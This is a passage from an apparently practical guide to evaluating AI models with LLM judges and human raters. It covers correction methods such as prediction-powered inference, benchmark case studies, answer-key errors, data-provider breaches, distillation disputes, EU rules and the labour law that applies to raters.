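Here b is the true share of good answers, p is the share of good answers the judge accepts, and q is the share of bad answers it rejects.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. If 70% of a system's answers are good, the judge accepts 75.5% of all the answers. A developer who requires 75% good answers before release would approve the system by mistake. As with contaminated labels, judging 100,000 answers instead of 1,000 would cut the margin of error from 2.7 percentage points to 0.3 but leave the bias unchanged.

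The same judge reports 88.5% for a system whose answers are good 90% of the time. It measures a gap of 13 points between the two systems when the true gap is 20, because its bias depends on the system being judged. A bias that was the same for every system would preserve their ranking, but the bias can vary enough to change the order, for example when a judge favours answers in its own style.

In an extreme case, the judge's own answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key. If every evaluated system gets right everything the judge does, any question a system gets right and the judge gets wrong is marked as an error, so the best system ranks last. Dorner and colleagues also used Llama 3 70B's answers to rank the ten best models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly, but the ranking was still badly distorted.

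An AI judge that agrees with people most of the time can still rank two systems in the wrong order. At 85% agreement, its score for each system can be off by up to 15 points in either direction, so the order is guaranteed to be right only if the systems are more than 30 points apart. Guaranteeing the order of two systems that are two points apart would require agreement above 99%.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found that comparing machine translation systems using only scores from GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, gave very narrow 95% confidence intervals. These intervals contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time.

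### The corrected estimate

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a judge's scores on many items with human labels on a few. The alternative annotator test decides whether a model can replace raters, whereas this method keeps some human labels in the final estimate and can use a judge that would fail the test. In its simplest form:

estimate = judge's mean over all items + mean of (human score − judge's score) on a random sample

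variance = Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n

J is the judge's score, H is the human score, N is the number of items only the judge scores, and n is the number people also label. When N is large, the first term of the variance is close to zero. The second term depends on how much the judge's errors vary, so a judge that always scores exactly ten points too high does not make the estimate less accurate.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers from a chatbot. People and the judge both score another 200, drawn at random from the same source:

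| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 133 | 3 |
| People reject | 23 | 41 |

People accept 68% of the sample and the judge accepts 78%, so the correction is −10 points and the estimate is 70%.

This version can be less precise than using the human labels alone if the judge is poor. A weight, λ, solves that problem:

estimate = H̄ + λ(J̄ − J̄ₛ)

H̄ is the human mean on the sample, J̄ₛ is the judge's mean on the same sample and J̄ is its mean on the other items. At λ = 0, the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 the result is the simple correction above. The best weight is:

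λ = Cov(H, J) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(J)]

With this weight, and with ρ as the correlation between human and judge scores, the variance is:

Var(H)/n × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

In the example, ρ is about 0.7 and the best λ is 0.77, which gives an estimate of 69.5%. The margin of error is 4.7 points, compared with 6.5 for the 200 human labels alone. Without the judge, the developer would need about 380 human labels to get the same margin of error.

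The labelled sample must be random, or reweighted to correct for unequal chances of selection, as in a routing audit. The same method works when a user simulator replaces the judge and people repeat a random sample of the simulator's tasks.

### How many human labels a judge saves

When the judge scores a very large number of items, the share of human labels it saves is ρ². At a correlation of 0.7, that is 49%. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning a study with fewer judged items. Applied to an evaluation that would need 400 labels from people alone, it gives these requirements:

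| Correlation between judge and people | Human labels, 1,000 items judged | Human labels, 10,000 items judged | Minimum, however many items are judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 378 | 365 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 333 | 303 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 254 | 208 | 204 |
| 0.9 | 112 | 79 | 76 |

Using a better AI judge reduces the number of human ratings needed far more than having the judge score more items. However, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings is usually estimated from a small pilot, and an overestimate will make the study too small. The correlation can also differ between qualities of the same answer. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a model ranged from a weighted κ of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities.

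AI judges can reduce the number of human annotations needed even in very small studies. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) added judgements from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human annotations in a test of product search. The standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50, a level that would otherwise have required about 48 human annotations. In a production system at Amazon, 100 labels and two hours of expert time were enough to pick the best of three versions, and a live test with customers confirmed the ranking.

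To compare two systems, the developer should have people score both on the same inputs. The relevant correlation is then between the human and judge score differences. In Gao and colleagues' six translation datasets, using different inputs for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average. They also warn that with few human labels, the usual significance test can indicate differences that don't exist. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the observed differences to estimate what chance would produce, was more reliable in their simulations.

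Some developers instead try to remove a bias they suspect, such as a preference for long answers, but this can make the judge worse. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), length was a real sign of quality in one set of summaries (its correlation with human scores was 0.79), and correcting for it made the best summaries harder to find. Human labels on a random sample show the judge's error without requiring the developer to guess its cause.

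### The factor-of-two limit

A developer testing a new model often has no judge that is better than the model. Dorner and colleagues proved that correction can then at best halve the number of human labels needed. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the saving factor, 1/(1 − ρ²), cannot exceed 2, however many items the judge scores.

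Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge gives ten wrong verdicts. The judge is most useful if all ten mistakes are false alarms, so that it flags the ten wrong answers and ten right ones. The 80 answers it accepts are then all right, and each flagged answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. Each flagged answer therefore has a variance of 0.25, and the 20 together contribute 5 units. Without the judge, the total would be 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 units. For the same precision, people need to label only five-ninths as many items as they would without the judge, a saving factor of 1.8. The saving is smaller if some of the judge's mistakes are missed wrong answers. As the model and judge both approach perfect accuracy, the factor approaches 2.

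An AI judge can agree with people very often and still be useless for correction. For example, 90% of this model's answers are correct, so a judge that accepts all of them is right 90% of the time, but its verdicts have no correlation with whether an answer is correct.

The proof assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that the human labels are correct, and that people label a random sample. It also assumes that the estimate is unbiased and uses no other information about the questions. Judging must be about as hard as answering, since the proof compares the judge's accuracy with the model's. The most promising way around the limit is therefore to make judging easier, for example with a reference answer or a detailed rubric. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. Developers with plenty of labelled data can also train a specialised judge.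 The limit may not apply when they test a weaker, cheaper model.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and a set of chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one. It was often well below 2, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. The models tested are old, but the theorem applies to new ones too. It also covers crowdworkers who stand in for experts, since crowdworkers' labels can be biased in the same way.

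Human preferences are often difficult to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2, used as a judge, agreed with 68.34% of human choices between chatbot responses. If each side won about half the comparisons, the correlation between the judge's choices and people's would be about 0.37, and using the judge would save only 13% of the human labels. The paper proposes training a classifier to find comparisons where the judge is likely to agree with people.

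### Choosing which items people label

The judge's scores can also help choose which items people label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* on three preference datasets and 19 systems that answer questions with cited evidence. People had already labelled every item, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal only those for the items a method selected, and compare the method's estimate with the result from all the labels.

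The simplest method works very well:

1. Have the judge score every item.
2. Sort the items into ten bands by score.
3. Have people label a random sample from each band, in proportion to its size.
4. Average the human labels in each band and weight each average by the band's share of all items.

The judge's scores only ensure that the sample contains the right mix of items that look good and bad, and don't enter the final average. On the preference datasets, with a quarter of the items labelled, sampling without the bands gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling with them.

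With ten bands, even the best possible linear correction lowered the error by only another 1% to 5%. Without bands, correction lowered it by 5% to 38% on the preference datasets. The two methods mostly use the same information, so combining them reduces the error by less than the sum of their separate reductions. Fewer bands suit a developer with few labels. With 100 labels on one dataset, ten bands in each of four task groups left most bands with only two labels, and five bands per group worked better.

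In theory, people should label more items in the bands where their labels vary most, but those bands are hard to identify in advance. When Liu and colleagues estimated the variation from the judge's confidence, the change in error across the 19 systems ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about the answers in its highest band, so the method cut the human labels there from 25 to 5, even though people rejected 23% of the answers in that band.

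Labelling a small pilot first to locate the variation gave mixed results. Quotas based only on the pilot did worse than quotas based on the judge's confidence for all 19 systems. Averaging the two sets of quotas did better for 17 of the 19, but the 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference data, the average helped in one of eight comparisons. RobustASI, a published method that actively selects individual items, beat simple banding for only four systems.

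Kim's calculations also suggest modest gains from unequal sampling. Suppose a judge explains 80% of the variation in human scores for one type of item and 30% for another, with 500 items of each type. To match 200 human labels, the best split needs 94 labels, 33 of the first type and 61 of the second. Sampling both types equally needs about 101. A bad split can need 195, so a developer without good evidence about the judge is safer sampling in proportion to the number of items of each type.

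Developers can also buy extra labels from a model when experts are scarce. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study this approach for using records of an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would have performed. They found that a few labels from a biased source can improve the estimate, but many can make it worse. For example, if four recorded outcomes vary by 0.5 around their mean, the old rule chose the action half the time, and the model's labels are 0.2 too high, their local formula favours adding two or three of the model's labels, while adding 20 is worse than adding none.

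### Probabilities instead of verdicts

An AI judge may return "acceptable" whether it gives that label a probability of 51% or 99%. Keeping the probability preserves that difference, usually at no extra cost. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models to label opinion in news sentences, hate speech in comments and types of protest, with a probability for every category. They estimated how these categories varied between sources, places or years, using either the probabilities or only each model's top choice.

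Without human correction, probabilities gave lower errors in only five of nine comparisons. With a simple human correction, they gave lower errors in all nine, by 3% to 21%. A more elaborate correction, which learned from the human labels how to use the models' output, reduced this advantage to between 0.6% and 4%.

Probabilities saved 6% to 12% of human labels on opinion and 7% to 11% on protests at the smaller budgets. On hate speech, the savings ranged from about zero to 6%, depending on the model. The probabilities can be inaccurate, because the human labels correct them, but they must distinguish items that would otherwise get the same label. Dorner and colleagues also found that probabilities increased the savings on MMLU, but the savings factor stayed below 2 when the evaluated model was better than the judge.

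### Rankings and leaderboards

A method that estimates most systems' scores more accurately can still choose the wrong winner, because a ranking depends on errors in the differences between scores. With 250 labels per system, Liu and colleagues' confidence-based quotas reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems but identified the best one in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels, the quotas chose the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling. A developer who needs to choose a system should therefore test how often the method identifies the best one.

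On public leaderboards such as Arena, users vote between two anonymous models, and the site often uses earlier votes to select the pairs, for instance to separate models that are close together. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring this selection can produce the wrong ranking even with unlimited votes. Its method uses the same kind of importance weighting as HyPAC, so votes on rarely selected pairs count for more, and then uses the weighted votes to correct an AI judge's predictions.

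More precise rankings would be valuable. In an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, the data were consistent with the top model ranking anywhere from 1 to 29. In Sargent and colleagues' simulations, their method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision. They also proved that unless the judge is perfect, the site must keep choosing some pairs of models at random. If it stops comparing certain pairs, it can't measure the judge's errors on them.

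### HealthBench and the reuse of expert rubrics

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses experts' time mainly before any model takes the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 scenarios covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations came from synthetic generation and from people who tried to make models fail. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

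GPT-4.1 then checks each response against the criteria. This is easier than answering the question, so the factor-of-two limit may not apply. Because GPT-4.1 does the grading, other developers can also reuse the doctors' work without hiring doctors again. For example, anyone can run the public version in Inspect Evals, *HealthBench*, on a new model.

The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1's grades matched doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades matched one another. That supports using it for large comparisons, but GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model and was also grading OpenAI's models. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output, and average agreement with doctors doesn't rule out this bias. A developer could have doctors grade a random sample from each model under comparison and use those grades to correct each model's score separately.

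In tests from September 2024, doctors could improve older models' responses by editing them, while doctors who wrote responses without a model scored lowest. By April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1 also outscored the doctors. This result doesn't show that the models know more medicine, because doctors' knowledge went into the scoring criteria as well as the responses. A doctor writing a short reply may leave out something that another doctor put in the criteria.

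HealthBench was already becoming less useful for distinguishing between models in 2025. OpenAI published scores for seven models on a subset of criteria that at least two doctors had validated, and all were between 82.6% and 92.8%. The top score on the hard subset was 31.6%, which left much more room for improvement. All seven models are now old, so these figures show how difficult the test was early on, not what current models can do.

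### GDPval and blind comparison by experts

GDPval also needs experts to judge the models' finished work. Its main measure is a blind comparison, in which an expert sees a model's work and a professional's work without knowing which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations across nine sectors, and the full set has 30 tasks for each, or 1,320 in total. Of these, 220 are public, and OpenAI offers an experimental automatic grader for them.

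This approach suits work that no rubric fully describes, but every new model requires more expert time. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (September 2025) reported that experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professionals' 47.6% of the time, the best result among the models tested. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% on Patwardhan and colleagues' test. With 220 tasks, the margin of error near 50% is about 6.6 points, so the test can detect a gain as large as the one from 47.6% to 70.9% but can't reliably separate two models a point or two apart.

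Presentation may also influence the experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 45% to 48% on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides. The tasks differed between formats, so the gap could reflect real differences in skill. A developer could check whether presentation matters by having experts compare the same content in several formats.

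Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes GDPval as the closest to saturation of three tests of economically valuable work, so it now has less room to measure improvement. Its tasks take a professional about a day, but the instructions contain everything needed, and the model doesn't have to deal with a messy workplace. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model can complete a well-defined assignment than that it can do a whole job.

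Expert comparisons are hard to repeat over time. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, warns that another group of experts would produce different numbers and that adding newer models becomes infeasible once the original experts are unavailable. To connect the results, a developer can have new experts regrade some of the old comparisons. If they prefer the older model's work five percentage points more often than the first group did, the developer shouldn't count a five-point gain by a newer model as progress.

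Developers also have to decide which kinds of work need new tests. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 selected tests cover at least one task in only 208 of 923 occupations. Mercor sells the expert labour needed to build more tests, and it left out tests that models had already mastered, which makes coverage look lower. Its comparison between fields is more useful. The tests include tasks from 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations but only 12 of 89 in healthcare practice.

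### Wrong answers in expert-written tests

Like the routing methods, prediction-powered inference treats the human label as the truth. Wang and Li note that correction can't fix errors in the human labels.

Such errors are common enough to affect results. MMLU-Redux, one of the tests in the HyPAC experiments, is a re-examined version of MMLU. The 2024 paper that introduced it estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions had errors, such as a wrong answer key or an unclear question. In virology, it found errors in 57% of the questions examined. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of very hard questions written by academic experts. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's team later estimated an expert disagreement rate of about 18% for a sample of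 biology, chemistry and health questions.

Selecting questions that models fail can concentrate these errors. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50. Current models correctly answer 90% of the other 950, and they never give the experts' wrong answers. If the developer keeps only the questions the models are marked as failing, 95 have correct reference answers and 50 have wrong ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 34%.

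Errors in the official answers can also reverse a ranking. Suppose four of 100 official answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 96. Another model misses three of the other questions but makes the same four mistakes as the experts, so it scores 97 and ranks first. This becomes more likely as models improve, because the differences between their scores are smaller than the test's error rate.

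A developer can find many of these errors by having new experts review questions on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the official one. The reviewers should answer blind, then settle differences using published evidence. They also need to check a random sample of questions on which the models match the official answer. Otherwise, they will miss the errors that raise the models' scores.

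## Confidentiality, rights in model outputs, vendor independence and labour law

A developer may be unable to use the option that is best on quality, cost and time. Giving work to human raters reveals the developer's plans to outsiders, and using model-written data can breach the model owner's terms. A supplier may have ties to a competitor, and labour law can change what raters cost.

### Confidentiality and the Mercor breach

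Raters have to see part of what a developer is planning to do their work. A batch of "stumpers" with rubrics shows where a model fails and what its maker wants to fix next. A private test loses its value if the questions reach a rival or end up in training data. Some raters also work on projects for several AI companies within a few months.

This material can also leak through the provider's computer systems. In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used free tool that connects applications to AI services. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the code stole login credentials and that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded data.

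It is less clear how much customer material leaked. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Nolan described as unconfirmed the reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had leaked. Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and was investigating, and a Meta spokesman confirmed this. By then, workers had filed at least seven class actions alleging that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims.

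In June, Mercor (2026) said that the effect on customer information was "very limited", because many customers run their projects on their own platforms, and that all the frontier labs had since increased their work with it. Mercor has an interest in reassuring customers, and it gave no figures and didn't mention Meta's pause. But its revenue growth in the first half of 2026 suggests that few large customers left for long.

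Hosting the work on the developer's own platform is a useful precaution, though raters can still copy what they see. A developer can also split a project between providers so that none of them sees the whole plan, or keep the most sensitive part with in-house raters. An unnoticed leak is often much worse than having to replace the test, because the developer believes inflated scores. If 1,000 questions cost $20 each and the chance of a leak is 2%, the expected replacement cost is only $400.

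Synthetic data isn't automatically more private. Prompts sent to a hosted model pass through another company's servers, and a pipeline that uses several models may well depend on a tool like LiteLLM. On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published another malicious version, despite the security changes made after March. A user who checked only the signature would have accepted it. A developer can keep its prompts in-house by running an open model on its own machines, but someone still has to vet the software around the model.

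### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI's *Business terms*, as posted in June 2026, bar customers from using output to "develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) made two exceptions, one for training models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as customers didn't distribute or sell them, and one for fine-tuning models that OpenAI provided. OpenAI's services agreement makes the ban subject to a "Permitted Exception", so a developer should read the current definition before relying on the 2023 wording. Anthropic's commercial terms are broader because they forbid using the service to build a competing product, not only a competing model.

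Under the 2023 exceptions, a company could have trained a comment filter on GPT labels, as Hakimi and colleagues did, and used it on its own website. The exceptions didn't cover selling the filter, so to sell it, the company would have had to argue that its product didn't compete with OpenAI's.

The restriction can also apply to a developer who pays people to write every training example. If a rival's model grades the developer's model during training, those grades are outputs too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that Claude acted as a reward model. Using a rival's model to test a finished system, without feeding the scores back into training, is easier to defend, but some terms are worded broadly enough to make legal advice worthwhile.

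### The distillation disputes of 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate, and says leading labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. It objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, which it said redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

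EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives later figures from Anthropic. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives daily averages.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
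| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency also named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, and later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to hold China back.

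Both sides accept that the method is common, so they are arguing about permission and about who was behind the accounts. Anthropic holds most of the evidence on the accounts and competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much any model improved as a result. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress.

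The dispute also affects honest customers, because Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow skill, and a legitimate synthetic-data project can look similar. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's early estimate that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. Some ordinary developers had to update their software, and the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. In a run of a million requests, that could still leave hundreds of items missing, possibly not at random. A developer with permission to generate data in bulk should agree the project with the model's owner in advance and check which requests fail.

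### Synthetic routes that stay open

A developer can use its own models freely, and rules or ordinary software can generate data without a model. The tax calculations and fictional search questions described earlier need no permission from an outside model provider.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main alternative for everything else. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 do not restrict training on model outputs. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence also allows it, but a developer who distributes the resulting model must start its name with "Llama". Banerjee and colleagues used open models to generate and judge their preference data, so this approach can work, although a weaker generator may limit quality.

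Some of the companies accused of distillation also make popular open models. A developer who downloads one hasn't signed Anthropic's terms, so the alleged breach isn't theirs. But Stan's report mentions US threats of sanctions, which could disrupt a project built on such a model. If that happened, the developer could use records of which model generated each item to find what to replace.

Buying data from someone else doesn't remove the problem. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that buying third parties' conversations with chatbots is a channel that remains hard to stop. Raters who secretly paste in a chatbot's answers create the same problem on a smaller scale. Contracts should therefore require the data provider to state which models it used and to pay for replacing any undeclared model output.

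### The EU's training-data summary

The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of the content they used for training. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data. The developer must state whether it or someone working for it generated training data with AI, what kind of data this was, such as text or images, and which models on the market produced it. For models that aren't on the market, including the developer's own, a general description is enough.

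The developer doesn't have to publish the data or list individual items. But naming the models that generated the data can reveal that the developer used a rival's model, which makes it harder to hide a breach of the provider's terms. The need to name models also gives developers a reason to reject a dataset if the seller can't identify the model that generated it, even when the items pass every quality check.

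### Suppliers with ties to a rival

In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, then one of the largest data providers. The shares carried no votes, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work and kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale also worked for Meta's direct competitors, and its projects for them showed what those companies were trying to improve.

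Scale said it would remain independent and protect customers' data. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had expected to spend about $200 million with it that year but now planned to cut ties. OpenAI also confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, although it had begun doing so before the deal. Scale laid off about 14% of its staff the following month. The risk that Meta might see a customer's data was enough to make that customer look elsewhere, even without evidence that Meta had seen any.

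Switching providers mid-project means paying to train new raters. A developer can limit this cost by owning its codebooks, gold items and rater records, keeping a second supplier on a small share of the work, and requiring notice of any change in ownership. Depending on a rival's model carries a similar risk, since the rival can change the terms or withdraw access.

A conflict of interest also arises when one firm sells training data and publishes the test. Surge AI, for example, sells environments and runs the *DAYJOB* test. Even if the firm doesn't cheat, its test can favour its data, because a model can learn the habits of people who write both along with the skill. Training in Surge's Corecraft improved a model more on Corecraft's own tasks than on outside benchmarks. This isn't evidence of manipulation, since gains are usually larger on tasks that resemble the training data, but a buyer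 who saw only the Corecraft scores would overestimate the gains on other tasks. Developers should get the test they base their decision on from a different supplier or write it themselves.

### Contractor status and the price of human work

Data providers usually hire raters as independent contractors, who generally pay their own payroll taxes and have no right to overtime or a minimum wage. In California, to treat a worker as a contractor, a firm must normally show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. The second condition is hard to meet for a company whose business is making data. The law exempts some licensed professions, so a doctor's status may differ from a crowdworker's.

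Former raters sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that the firms had wrongly classified them as contractors. The US Department of Labor reportedly dropped a separate investigation of Scale in May 2025, which left the workers' claims under state law unresolved. The 2026 class actions against Mercor that Bindley describes mainly concern personal data, so a win for those workers wouldn't necessarily make them employees.

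Reclassifying contractors as employees could raise prices considerably. Suppose a contractor earns $20 an hour for 30 recorded hours and spends another six unpaid hours reading instructions. The provider pays $600. If it had to pay an employee for all 36 hours, plus the employer's 7.65% contribution to Social Security and Medicare, the same work would cost about $775, or 29% more.

Mixed pipelines would also become more expensive, but by fewer dollars per item. In the earlier accounting example, a 29% rise would increase the cost of a human-written problem from $20 to about $25.80, and the cost of an accepted model draft from $4.02 to about $5.20. Using the model would then save nearly $21 per item, up from about $16.

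The EU's Platform Work Directive gave member states until December 2, 2026 to adopt a legal presumption that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise. For contracts that began before that date, the presumption covers only the period from then on. The directive applies to work done in the EU, including online work, wherever the platform is based. It covers only firms that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, and national law determines what counts as control, so not every rater will count as an employee.

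Its rules on those systems also apply to genuine contractors. A person has to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, so a provider can't do this automatically based on a fraud score. Platforms also may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect personal data while they aren't working, which limits some forms of rater monitoring. They can still compare a selfie with the worker's own identity document, but not search a database of faces to identify someone. A developer that needs raters in several EU countries should ask for a separate quote for each, since obligations for the same work may now differ by country.
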